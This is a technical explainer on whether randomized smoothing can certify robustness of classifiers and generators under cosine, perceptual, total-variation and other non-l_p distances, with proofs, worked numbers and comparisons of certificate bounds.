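# Can randomized smoothing certify robustness in cosine, perceptual and other non-l_p distances?

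## Smoothing certificates and the distances they are stated in

Randomized smoothing is a way to make a machine-learning model provably stable. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it is also the most common answer for every input within a certain distance of the original.

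Neural networks do not have this stability by default. An attacker can usually make a network misclassify an image by changing it in a way no person would notice, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Most early defences worked only until someone designed a stronger attack, so researchers turned to defences with proofs of robustness.

Such a proof has to define "small change". *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x' that the model classifies differently from x even though d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is some distance and ε a small number. The threat model is the set of inputs the attacker may use, here every x' within ε of x. A certificate is a proof that the output cannot change anywhere in that set, and the certified radius is the largest ε the proof covers.

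These definitions don't require a particular formula for d, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states its own for an arbitrary metric space. But most published certificates use an l_p norm of the pixel differences. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

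### The Gaussian certificate

The standard result comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under this noise. Call that class A and its probability p_A. If p_A exceeds one half, g returns A for every x' whose l2 distance from x is less than

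R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that all the remaining probability goes to a single rival class. A separate bound p_B on the runner-up gives the more general radius (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.282 and R is 0.641. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size R could change one pixel by 163 of the 255 grey levels, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each.

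Suppose an attacker shifts x by δ, so that the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. The proof considers all base classifiers that give A with probability p_A around x (0.9 in the example) and finds the one that gives A least often around x + δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best statistical tests, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of giving A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a shift of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.641 lowers it to one half, where A can lose its majority. The proof uses no fact about f except p_A, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

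Earlier proofs for the same construction gave smaller radii. The radius R cannot be improved using the class probabilities alone, because for every δ longer than R, Cohen and colleagues exhibit a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed answer changes. The region that Gaussian noise certifies is therefore exactly an l2 ball, and a better analysis of the same noise cannot give it another shape without more information about f. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would produce other regions, such as general l_p balls.

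Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies of x (100 in the 2019 experiments), run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Draw a much larger fresh batch (100,000), count how often the guessed class comes up, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, at 99.9% confidence.
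3. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class together with the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

The bound reaches 0.9 when class A wins about 90,300 of the 100,000 draws. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and certifying one image from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if every draw agrees, the bound on p_A stays below 1, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 draws.

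A large p_A also depends on training. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, which is about 300 times the certified radius in the example. Images with that much noise look very different from ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. By 2026 the l2 figures are much higher. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying, reports 74% and 64% at the same radii on a sample of 100 test images. Lipschitz networks,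 whose design limits how fast the output can change, give certificates that need no sampling and hold with certainty, but the best ImageNet result in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is 22.4% at radius 1.0.

### Where l_p distance and visible change part ways

A larger l2 radius is useful only to the extent that l2 distance matches what people count as a small change, and often it does not. For example, suppose a 224×224 grey-scale image is black on the left half and white on the right. Shifting its contents one pixel to the right looks the same to a viewer, but it turns a column of 224 pixels from white to black. The l2 distance is therefore √224, or about 15, which is more than twenty times the radius of 0.641. Brightening every pixel of a photograph that size by five grey levels, which is also hard to see, moves it an l2 distance of 4.4.

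Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make deployed models secure, and the choice of distance is part of their case. They grant that l_p threat models make attacks easy to construct and match a rough idea of perceptibility. But rotations and translations are unlikely to fall inside such a threat model, and their l_p distance may not reflect how hard they are to carry out or detect. The defender has to cover every change, because an attacker needs only one that works.

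A certified radius can shrink sharply even when it is converted from one l_p norm to another. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate of radius r in l_p guarantees robustness in l_q only up to a radius of min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r, where d is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so an l2 radius of 0.641 protects against an l∞ attacker only up to 0.0017 per value. This is less than half of one grey level, so an attacker who changes every value by a single level is already outside the certified region.

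Their central objection is that a certificate establishes that an answer is stable, even if the answer is wrong. They imagine a classifier that gives the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and an attacker who can read the certified radius can avoid searching within it for adversarial examples.

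A better choice of distance would help with rotations and translations, and with mismatched norms when the defender knows which distance the attacker will use. It would not prevent wrong answers from being certified, which can happen in any distance. Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete certificate still adds some security, but they worry more that users will read "guarantee" as complete protection. Among other remedies, they call for certificates beyond l_p norms, such as edit-distance certificates for models that classify sequences.

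### Properties of a distance

Replacing l2 is harder than writing down a new formula, because proofs rely on particular properties of the distance. A metric has three of them. It is symmetric, so d(a, b) = d(b, a). It is zero only when a and b are identical. And it obeys the triangle inequality: d(a, c) is at most d(a, b) + d(b, c), so a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route. A pseudometric keeps the first and third properties but may be zero for two different points. Some useful measures satisfy only a relaxed triangle inequality,

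d(a, c) ≤ γ · (d(a, b) + d(b, c)),

for a constant γ of at least 1.

All seven distances in the table are symmetric. They differ in the other two properties.

| Distance | What it measures | Zero only for identical inputs? | Triangle inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | Straight-line distance between two vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine distance | One minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors | No, rescaling a vector costs nothing | Relaxed, γ = 2 |
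| Angle | The angle between two vectors | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| LPIPS | Weighted squared differences between a fixed network's normalized activations on two images | Not guaranteed | Relaxed, γ = 2 |
| Image total variation distance (TVD) | Sum of absolute neighbour-to-neighbour differences in the image x − x' | No, uniform brightening costs nothing | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance | Least total cost, amount times distance, of moving one distribution's mass to form another | Yes | Yes |
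| Edit distance | Fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another | Yes | Yes |

Cosine distance violates the ordinary triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the outer two are at cosine distance 1, but each is only 0.29 from the middle one, for a total of 0.59. The angle between vectors satisfies the inequality, since 45 + 45 = 90, even though both measures rank pairs in the same order. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) point out in *Center Smoothing* that cosine distance is proportional to the squared straight-line distance between unit vectors. Squared distances satisfy the relaxed inequality with γ = 2. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is also a sum of squares, so the same constant applies.

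Image total variation distance (TVD), which compares images, is different from the total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions, such as the distributions of the noisy copies of x and of x'. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

### The question Kumar and Goldstein left open

A distance can enter a certificate in two places. On the input it limits how far the attacker may move x. On the output it limits how far the answer may move in response. The condition that gives Lipschitz networks their name has both:

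d_out(f(x), f(x')) ≤ L · d_in(x, x'),

with a constant L and two distances that need not be alike. For a classifier the output side is easy to overlook, because the predicted class either changes or stays the same. A model that produces an image or a set of objects needs a real distance there.

Papers on certification often don't distinguish between distances on the input and distances on the output, so "certified in perceptual distance" can refer to either. Kumar and Goldstein's method, center smoothing, uses the new distances on the output. It takes an l2 limit ε₁ on the attacker's change to the input and returns a bound ε₂ on how far the output can move, in a distance such as LPIPS or TVD. In one experiment, the attacker changes the 128 numbers from which a generator produces a picture. The change to those numbers is measured in l2, and the certificate bounds the resulting LPIPS change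 in the picture. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) likewise starts with the output, certifying how far a model's internal features can move, and then converts that bound into an input radius within which the predicted class stays fixed.

Kumar and Goldstein leave open whether center smoothing can handle input perturbations beyond l_p attacks, under more natural threat models such as "adversaries bounded by total variation distance, perceptual distance, cosine distance". By total variation distance they mean the image distance TVD. They had some reason for optimism, because center smoothing does not depend critically on Gaussian noise or an l2 attacker, and any progress on input distances could combine with their output bounds. However, Gaussian noise on the pixels certifies an l2 ball and nothing larger. Certifying against an attacker limited by cosine or perceptual distance needs something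 more, such as a different kind of noise or an inequality that converts the new distance into l2.

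## What smoothing requires of the input distance

Every remedy needs a smoothing distribution for which the distance between two inputs limits how much the distributions of their noisy copies can differ. This condition requires less of a distance than the metric axioms do. The Gaussian proof compares the distribution of noisy copies of x with that of noisy copies of x', and it uses the distance between x and x' only to limit how much these two distributions can differ.

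### The total variation condition

Let S(x) be the smoothing distribution, meaning the distribution of noisy inputs that the smoothed classifier draws for the input x. With Gaussian noise, S(x) is a normal distribution centred on x. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, write the condition for any noise and any distance function d. For some increasing function ψ and all inputs x and x',

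TV(S(x), S(x')) ≤ ψ(d(x, x')).

TV limits the difference in the probability of every event, including "the base classifier answers A". The probability of A therefore cannot differ by more than ψ(d) between x and x':

p_A(x') ≥ p_A(x) − ψ(d(x, x')).

Class A keeps its majority as long as p_A − ψ(d) exceeds 1/2. Because ψ increases with distance, checking this condition at distance r also covers every closer x'. The certified radius is the largest r such that ψ(d) < p_A − 1/2 for every d < r. With a separate upper bound p_B on the runner-up's probability, it is enough that p_A − p_B exceeds 2ψ(d), since A's probability can fall by at most ψ(d) and the runner-up's can rise by at most ψ(d).

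To prove this, let g be any function of the noisy input with values between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the base classifier answers A and 0 otherwise. The average of g under S(x) exceeds its average under S(x') by the most when g is 1 where S(x) has the higher density and 0 elsewhere, and this largest gap is the TV. The argument also applies to class scores and, in image segmentation, to the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

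For Gaussian noise and l2 distance, Kumar and colleagues compute ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. For uniform noise of width b on every coordinate, the natural distance is l1, and ψ(d) = d/b. With b = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the certified l1 radius is 0.4. Changing the noise changes the distance for which ψ is small, but the rest of the argument can stay the same.

Some bound ψ exists for every choice of noise and distance, because TV never exceeds 1. But p_A never exceeds 1 either, so a certificate of radius r needs ψ(r) below 1/2. Noise that does not depend on x has ψ = 0 and certifies every radius, but the smoothed classifier then gives every input the same answer. Useful noise makes the distributions for nearby inputs overlap heavily, while keeping those for inputs from different classes distinct enough for a base classifier to tell apart.

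### Symmetry, detours and distance zero

The distance d need not be symmetric, because a certificate at x only concerns changes that start from x and so doesn't use d(x', x). For example, d could assign a larger distance to inserting a word than to deleting one. TV is symmetric, however, so if the condition holds for every ordered pair, TV is at most ψ(min{d(x, x'), d(x', x)}), and the noise must be strong enough to meet that bound.

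The distance also does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, because the argument goes from x to x' in one step, without a third input. It therefore holds for cosine distance and LPIPS, which satisfy only the relaxed version.

The remaining axiom is that only identical inputs are at distance zero. If it fails and ψ(0) = 0, different inputs at distance zero must have the same smoothing distribution, so the smoothed classifier must treat them alike. Examples are a vector and its double under cosine distance, and a photograph and a uniformly brighter copy under the image distance TVD. A classifier with a TVD certificate of this kind therefore cannot use overall brightness. This is harmless for recognizing dogs but could ruin a classifier that separates day from night.

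Kumar and colleagues use this effect deliberately for hue changes. They rotate an image's hues by a uniformly random angle, so every hue-shifted version of the image has the same smoothing distribution, and the certified accuracy does not fall with distance. A designer who wants to keep some of the lost information can accept a ψ(0) above zero. Inputs at distance zero may then receive slightly different noise, but every certificate starts with a loss of ψ(0).

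### Why the triangle inequality comes back

TV is a metric on probability distributions and obeys the triangle inequality even when d does not. This limits which functions ψ are possible.

Cutting the arc between two unit vectors at an angle θ (in radians) into n equal steps gives each step a cosine distance of 1 − cos(θ/n), which is about θ²/(2n²), so the steps add up to about θ²/(2n). For vectors at right angles, the direct cosine distance is 1, but 90 steps of one degree add up to 0.014, and 900 steps of a tenth of a degree to 0.0014.

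Noise with ψ(t) = t/2 for cosine distance would certify a cosine distance of 0.8, or an angle of 78 degrees, at p_A = 0.9, but it would also make the smoothed classifier constant. If an arc of angle θ is split into n equal steps, the TV between its ends is at most the sum of the TVs along the steps, which is at most about θ²/(4n). Since n can be arbitrarily large, the TV must be zero. S(x), and therefore the classifier's output, is then the same for every direction of x.

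The same thing happens with any ψ that shrinks faster than the square root of the distance, because n · ψ(θ²/(2n²)) then goes to zero as n grows. If ψ(t) = C√t, however, each step contributes about Cθ/(√2 · n), and the total stays at Cθ/√2 however fine the steps are. The square root of cosine distance is proportional to the Euclidean distance between unit vectors, which is a metric. A non-trivial cosine certificate is therefore a certificate for a metric, expressed in cosine units.

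Digital images cannot follow an arc exactly, because their values move in steps of one grey level, but this barely reduces the problem. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph whose vector has a length of about 200, changing one value by one level moves the image a cosine distance of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any two such photographs are at most 38 million of these steps apart, so if the length stays near 200 along the way, the cosine distances of the steps add up to less than 0.01. LPIPS has the same problem because it is also a squared distance. Along any path on which the network's normalized activations change smoothly, the LPIPS distances of many small steps add up to almost zero.

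### Concavity and shifts of a whole dataset

Kumar and colleagues also require ψ to be concave, meaning that its slope never increases. They need this for a guarantee about accuracy when a whole distribution of inputs shifts. The certificate for a single input does not use concavity.

They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance between the original distribution D and the shifted distribution D̃. Labels may not change. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the accuracy of the smoothed model on D and on D̃ differs by at most ψ(ε). The steps are:

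1. Pair each original input with a shifted input in the cheapest way, so that the average distance within pairs is at most ε.
2. Apply the single-input argument to each pair. The probability of a correct answer changes by at most ψ(d) for a pair at distance d.
3. Average over the pairs. Concavity enters here, through Jensen's inequality: the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average d, and so at most ψ(ε).

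Without concavity, an attacker could do more harm by moving fewer inputs farther while keeping the average distance the same. For example, if moving an input by 1 did more than ten times the harm of moving it by 0.1, then moving a tenth of the inputs by 1 would do more harm than moving all of them by 0.1. A designer can replace a non-concave ψ with the smallest concave function above it, which gives a weaker but valid bound.

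For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and an average l2 shift of 0.2, ψ is 0.159, so a smoothed model with 90% accuracy on the original data keeps at least 74% accuracy under any such shift. This bound holds even if an attacker leaves the hard-to-flip images alone and concentrates the shift on the others. When Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of attack on an undefended model for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy fell far below the smoothed model's certified accuracy.

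The procedure needs only one noisy copy of each input because it estimates an average over the dataset. Certifying the whole distribution therefore takes about as much computation as a standard certificate for one image, but it guarantees nothing about any particular image. The theorem also limits how well small perturbations can protect published data. These perturbations are meant to make a model trained on the data do well on perturbed images and badly on clean ones. If they are small on average, the smoothed model's accuracy on clean and perturbed images must be similar.

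### What the TV bound gives away

The TV condition is simple because it reduces two distributions to one number, but this reduction makes the certified radius smaller. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the exact Gaussian radius was 0.641. The TV bound requires 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 to be below 0.4, which gives a radius of 0.524.

At a shift of 0.524, a base classifier's probability of answering A can fall by the full 0.4 that the TV bound allows only if its boundary lies halfway between x and x'. Such a classifier answers A with probability 0.7 at x and 0.3 at x', but the example has p_A = 0.9. The worst classifier with p_A = 0.9 has its boundary further from x, so the same shift lowers its probability only to 0.59. The Neyman–Pearson argument gives the worst case for the actual value of p_A, whereas the TV bound covers the worst case over all values.

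Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, shows how the two bounds are related. Write H_λ for the largest value, over all functions f between 0 and 1, of λ times the average of f under S(x) minus its average under S(x'). Then for any λ ≥ 0,

p_A(x') ≥ λ · p_A(x) − H_λ.

Setting λ = 1 makes H_λ equal to the TV distance and gives the TV bound. Choosing the best λ for each p_A gives the exact bound. In the example, λ = 2.27 recovers the radius of 0.641.

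The next table compares three bounds for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. One of them uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities.

| p_A | Radius from TV | Radius from KL divergence | Exact radius (Neyman–Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| 0.75 | 0.319 | 0.268 | 0.337 |
| 0.9 | 0.524 | 0.505 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.659 | 0.898 | 1.163 |
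| 0.999 | 0.673 | 1.175 | 1.545 |

TV is nearly exact when the majority is slim, as Hayes also observes, and poor when it is large. However confident the classifier, the TV radius stays below 1.35σ. The KL bound overtakes it at a p_A of about 0.92. (The TV formula printed in Hayes's comparison divides p_A − p_B by 2 where the derivation gives 4. As printed it would yield 1.28 in the example, twice the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved to be the limit.)

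The exact bound is not always available for other distances, because it requires the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio between S(x) and S(x') for the worst x' within the radius. For Gaussian noise, that distribution depends only on the length of the shift, which makes the calculation easy. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extended exact certificates to much broader classes of noise, including discrete noise. When the ratio is intractable, it may still be possible to bound TV or a divergence.

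### Divergences between distributions

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a general definition. A smoothing guarantee is a distance between probability distributions paired with a function of p, the share of the vote at x. Two distributions must give the same majority answer whenever the distance between them is at most that function of p. Cohen's certificate fits this definition with the distance ‖δ‖₂/σ and the function |Φ⁻¹(p)|, and the TV bound fits it with TV and |p − 1/2|.

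The definition also applies to inputs that aren't images. Rosenfeld and colleagues take the input to be all the labels in a training set, and the distance to be the number of labels an attacker has flipped. They flip each label at random with probability q, train on the result, and use the prediction that would win a vote over all such random flips. If two sets of labels differ in r places, the KL divergence between their noisy versions is exactly r(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q). The KL bound certifies the prediction if this divergence is at most −½ · log(4p(1 − p)). With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, it certifies the prediction against up to four flipped labels.

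For linear classifiers they bound the vote analytically, which avoids training thousands of models. In telling dogs from fish, their classifier kept 81.3% certified accuracy against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. *CRFL* (2021), a defence for models that many parties train together, applies the same kind of framework to noise on the model's parameters.

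The KL bound comes from Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ by averaging a convex function of their density ratio, and KL and TV are both examples. The framework first bounds the divergence between S(x) and S(x') for every x' within the radius. It then finds the lowest probability A could have under any distribution whose divergence from S(x) is within that bound, even if no actual input produces that distribution. *CRFL* describes this step as a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve efficiently.

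Considering distributions that no input produces makes the certificate smaller, but it lets the distance d enter only through the bound on the divergence and the classifier only through p. When noise acts independently on each coordinate, KL divergences add across coordinates, so bounding them is often much easier than finding the worst likelihood ratio.

### Differential privacy with a general metric

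Researchers on privacy arrived at a closely related condition earlier. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database: changing one person's record may change the probability of any published result only by a small factor. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, let the factor depend on an arbitrary metric between databases. A random procedure M is private at level κ with respect to d if, for every event E,

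P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^(κ·d(x, x')) · P(M(x') ∈ E).

A smoothing certificate follows from treating the image as the database and its noisy copy as the published result. Any procedure that satisfies the inequality keeps TV below tanh(κd/2), so it meets the TV condition with that function as ψ. Using the factor directly certifies a larger distance. If p_A is 0.9, all other classes together have probability 0.1, which cannot reach one half until the factor reaches 5. This certifies a distance of 1.61/κ, compared with 0.85/κ from the TV bound. For several classes, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that class A stays on top if its average score is more than the square of the factor times every rival's, plus a small correction when the privacy guarantee allows exceptions.

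Smoothing began with *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which added a noise layer to a network and used the resulting level of differential privacy to derive certificates for input changes measured in p-norms. Its certified radii were smaller than those from every divergence that Hayes compared.

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) observe in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* that privacy and robustness are formally equivalent on arbitrary metric spaces when both use the same divergence. They choose the Rényi divergence, which includes KL as a limiting case. The equivalence follows directly from the definitions. It lets researchers carry noise designs from one field to the other, but it does not provide noise for a particular distance.

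A general recipe for any metric d is to draw the noisy input z with probability density proportional to e^(−κ·d(x, z)/2). By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x' changes d(x, z) by at most d(x, x') for every z. The exponential therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(κ·d(x, x')/2), and so does the constant that normalizes the density. Together, these two bounds give the inequality above, so this noise certifies robustness in any metric for which the constant is finite.

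Such noise can be far too strong to be useful. For l2 distance the constant is the same for every x, so the density can fall off twice as fast, as e^(−κ‖z − x‖₂). Certifying a radius of 0.641 at p_A = 0.9 through the probability factor requires κ = 2.51, which gives the noise a typical length of about 60,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Gaussian noise certifies the same radius with a typical length of 194.

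Much of that gap comes from bounding the worst ratio of probabilities, including ratios that almost never occur. f-differential privacy, a newer definition, avoids this loss by describing how well the best statistical test could tell M(x) from M(x'). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) restates smoothing in these terms. The formulation uses the same information as the Neyman–Pearson argument and allows any measure of distance between inputs, but one still has to find noise that makes M(x) and M(x') hard to tell apart when x and x' are close.

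### A certified distance that is not a norm

Fractional l_p distances show what designing noise for a distance involves. For p below 1, the formula (Σ|x_i − x'_i|^p)^(1/p) is not a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. With p = 1/2, changing two pixel values by 1 each gives a distance of 4, but making the changes one at a time gives two distances of 1, which add up to only 2. Without the final power of 1/p, the sum Σ|x_i − x'_i|^p is a metric. It is still not a norm, because doubling every change multiplies it by 2^p instead of 2.

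*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) certifies this metric by hiding detail instead of adding noise, as other methods do. For each pixel value, the method divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width Λ, starting from a random offset, and gives the base classifier only the two ends of the bin that contains the value. Two values that differ by δ fall into different bins with probability δ/Λ, or with certainty if δ exceeds Λ. If every pixel of x falls into the same bin as the corresponding pixel of x', the base classifier receives the same input for both images. The TV is therefore at most the sum, over all pixels, of the probability that the bins differ.

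With a fixed width this gives l1 distance divided by Λ, which Levine and Feizi had published a year earlier. The new step is to draw Λ at random for each pixel. The probability that two values fall into different bins then becomes an average over many widths, and its graph is a concave curve in δ. They prove that a suitable mixture of widths produces any smooth concave increasing curve that starts at 0 and stays at or below 1. For the curve δ^p/α, with α at least 1, the mixture is:

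- with probability 1 − 1/α, one bin for the whole range, which hides the pixel completely
- with probability p/α, a width of 1
- otherwise, a width between 0 and 1 with density p·Λ^(p−1)

The smoothed scores then change by at most 1/α times the metric, so ψ(t) = t/α. Suppose p = 1/2, α = 10, and the top class leads the runner-up by 0.8 in average score. The certified radius is then 0.8 · 10/2 = 4, which covers turning four values from black to white or changing forty values by 0.01 each. The drawback is that the base classifier receives no information about 90% of the pixel values on any one draw.

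The proof uses only each pixel's own distribution of bins, so the random choices for different pixels can depend on one another. Because digital images have a limited number of grey levels, Levine and Feizi can arrange these choices into a list short enough to evaluate in full. They compute the average exactly, so their certificates hold with certainty.

A simpler alternative is to reuse an l1 certificate. For changes between 0 and 1, δ is never larger than δ^p, so an l1 certificate of radius r also covers every image within r in the fractional metric. But the forty small changes in the example use up the whole fractional radius of 4 while amounting to only 0.4 in l1 distance. An l1 certificate of radius 4 would mostly cover images outside the fractional threat model. Levine and Feizi report that noise designed for the metric performs much better than this conversion. They also acknowledge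 that fractional attacks had not yet appeared in practice, so the result matters more as evidence that smoothing can certify a distance that is not a norm than as a practical defense.

### Three routes to a certificate

Certifying a new distance d requires a smoothing distribution whose ψ stays small for d. There are three ways to look for one.

- Contain the new ball in an l_p ball. If ‖x − x'‖₂ is at most c · d(x, x') for some constant c, then an existing Gaussian certificate of radius R covers every x' within R/c in the new distance. The classifier does not change. But c has to hold in the worst direction, which can make the radius tiny, and no finite c exists when d is zero for two different inputs. Cosine distance and TVD both rule out this route unless something else restricts the inputs.
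- Change coordinates. If some map T makes d(x, x') equal to the l_p distance between T(x) and T(x'), or to an increasing function of it, one can add standard noise to T(x) and train the base classifier on the result. Gaussian noise on normalized vectors does this for cosine distance. Inputs at distance zero cause no difficulty, because T sends them to the same point. The base classifier has to work from a noisy T(x), so whatever T discards is lost.
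- Design noise for the distance, as Levine and Feizi do. This applies even when d resembles no norm, but each distance then needs its own proof of a bound ψ. The noise must also leave enough of the input visible for p_A to be well above one half, which for some distances becomes harder as the number of input values grows.

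## Distances on the output and the cost of a weaker triangle inequality

An input certificate does not need the triangle inequality because its proof compares x with x' directly. Output certificates usually do need it. A classifier's noisy outputs fall into a few classes, so a vote can pick one, but a face detector or an image generator almost never produces exactly the same output twice. Center smoothing therefore returns an output near the center of the noisy outputs, and its certificate bounds how far that center can move. The proof compares the centers at x and x' through a third output, and this step requires the triangle inequality.

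### How center smoothing works

Let f be the base model and d a distance between its outputs. A ball of radius r around an output z is the set of all outputs within distance r of z. Kumar and Goldstein define the smoothed output at x as the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs f produces under Gaussian noise. An average would be less stable, since a single extreme output can move it a long way. The centre of the smallest ball does not change when an output already outside that ball moves further away.

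For a general metric, finding this ball exactly is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The practical procedure picks the centre from the sampled outputs instead:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x (10,000 by default) and run f on each.
2. For every output in the sample, compute the median distance to the others. Return the output with the smallest median.
3. Draw a fresh batch and check that the ball around the returned output, with that median as its radius, still holds close to half of the new outputs. If it does not, abstain.
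4. To certify against an l2 attack of size ε₁, draw m more outputs (a million by default) and measure their distances from the returned one. Let R be the radius that contains slightly more than a fraction p of them, where p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε₁/σ).
5. Report ε₂ = 3R as the furthest the smoothed output can move.

The constant Δ, 0.05 by default, allows for sampling error. The formula for p inverts the Gaussian bound from classification, replacing the event that the base classifier returns class A with the event that the output falls in this ball. The value p is the probability this event must have at x so that no attack of size ε₁ can reduce its probability below 1/2 + Δ. For attacks of size σ and 2σ, p is 0.87 and 0.983. With other noise that meets the TV condition, p becomes 1/2 + Δ + ψ(ε₁), and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

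### Why the centre moves by at most 2R

The proof is simplest with exact centres. Let c be the smoothed output at x and c' the smoothed output at x'. R is chosen so that the ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the noisy outputs at x'.

1. The smallest ball that holds half of the outputs at x' has centre c' and some radius r'. The ball around c also holds half of them, so r' is at most R.
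2. One ball holds more than half of the outputs and the other at least half. They must therefore have some output y in common.
3. Since y lies in both balls, d(c, y) ≤ R and d(c', y) ≤ r'. Symmetry turns the second inequality into d(y, c') ≤ r'.
4. By the triangle inequality, d(c, c') ≤ d(c, y) + d(y, c') ≤ R + r' ≤ 2R.

The factor of 2 is close to the best possible. Suppose the outputs are numbers, c = 1 and R = 1. At x', let 45% of the outputs be 0, 10% be 2 and 45% be 3.98. The ball of radius 1 around c contains 55% of them, as required. But the smallest ball containing at least half of them runs from 2 to 3.98, so the smoothed output is its centre, 2.99, which is 1.99 from c.

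The proof does not require different outputs to be a positive distance apart, so it also covers pseudometrics such as the image distance TVD. The guarantee is weaker for these distances. For example, a TVD certificate for a reconstructed image does not limit a uniform change of brightness.

Step 3 fails if d is asymmetric. Kumar and Goldstein fix this by replacing d(a, b) with either the maximum or the sum of d(a, b) and d(b, a). Both replacements are symmetric and keep the triangle inequality if d had it. For example, if d(a, b) is the number of pixels in mask a that are missing from mask b, the sum is the number of pixels on which the masks disagree. A bound on either replacement also bounds the original distance in both directions. For a given centre, the maximum never gives a larger bound than the sum, so it is the better choice when only one direction matters.

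### From 2R to 3R to 10R

The radius needed to cover half of the outputs is at most twice as large around a sampled centre as around the exact one. The smallest ball at x' contains at least half of all outputs, and any two outputs in it are within 2r' of each other. Each output in the ball therefore has a median distance of at most 2r' to all outputs, and the procedure returns an output whose median distance is no larger. Replacing r' by 2r' in the last step of the proof gives R + 2R = 3R.

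A relaxed triangle inequality with constant γ enters this argument twice. Two outputs in the smallest ball may now be 2γr' apart, and the final step multiplies the sum of the two distances by γ again. The certificate becomes

ε₂ = γ · (R + 2γR) = γ(1 + 2γ) · R.

For γ = 1 this is 3R. Cosine distance and LPIPS in its squared form have γ = 2, which gives 10R. With an exact centre, the proof uses the relaxed inequality only once, and the certificate is 2γR, or 4R for γ = 2.

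Comparing all pairs of 10,000 high-resolution images takes too much time and memory. Kumar and Goldstein instead draw about 30 candidate centres and compare each with a separate sample that they process in batches. The factors stay the same unless all 30 candidates fall outside the smallest ball, which has a probability below one in a billion.

### The square root and the angle

Cosine distance and LPIPS are squared Euclidean distances, apart from constant weights, so their square roots obey the ordinary triangle inequality. Center smoothing returns the same output when run with the square root, because taking roots preserves the order of distances and so doesn't change which output has the smallest median. The radius R becomes √R, the ordinary factor of 3 applies, and squaring the result gives (3√R)² = 9R.

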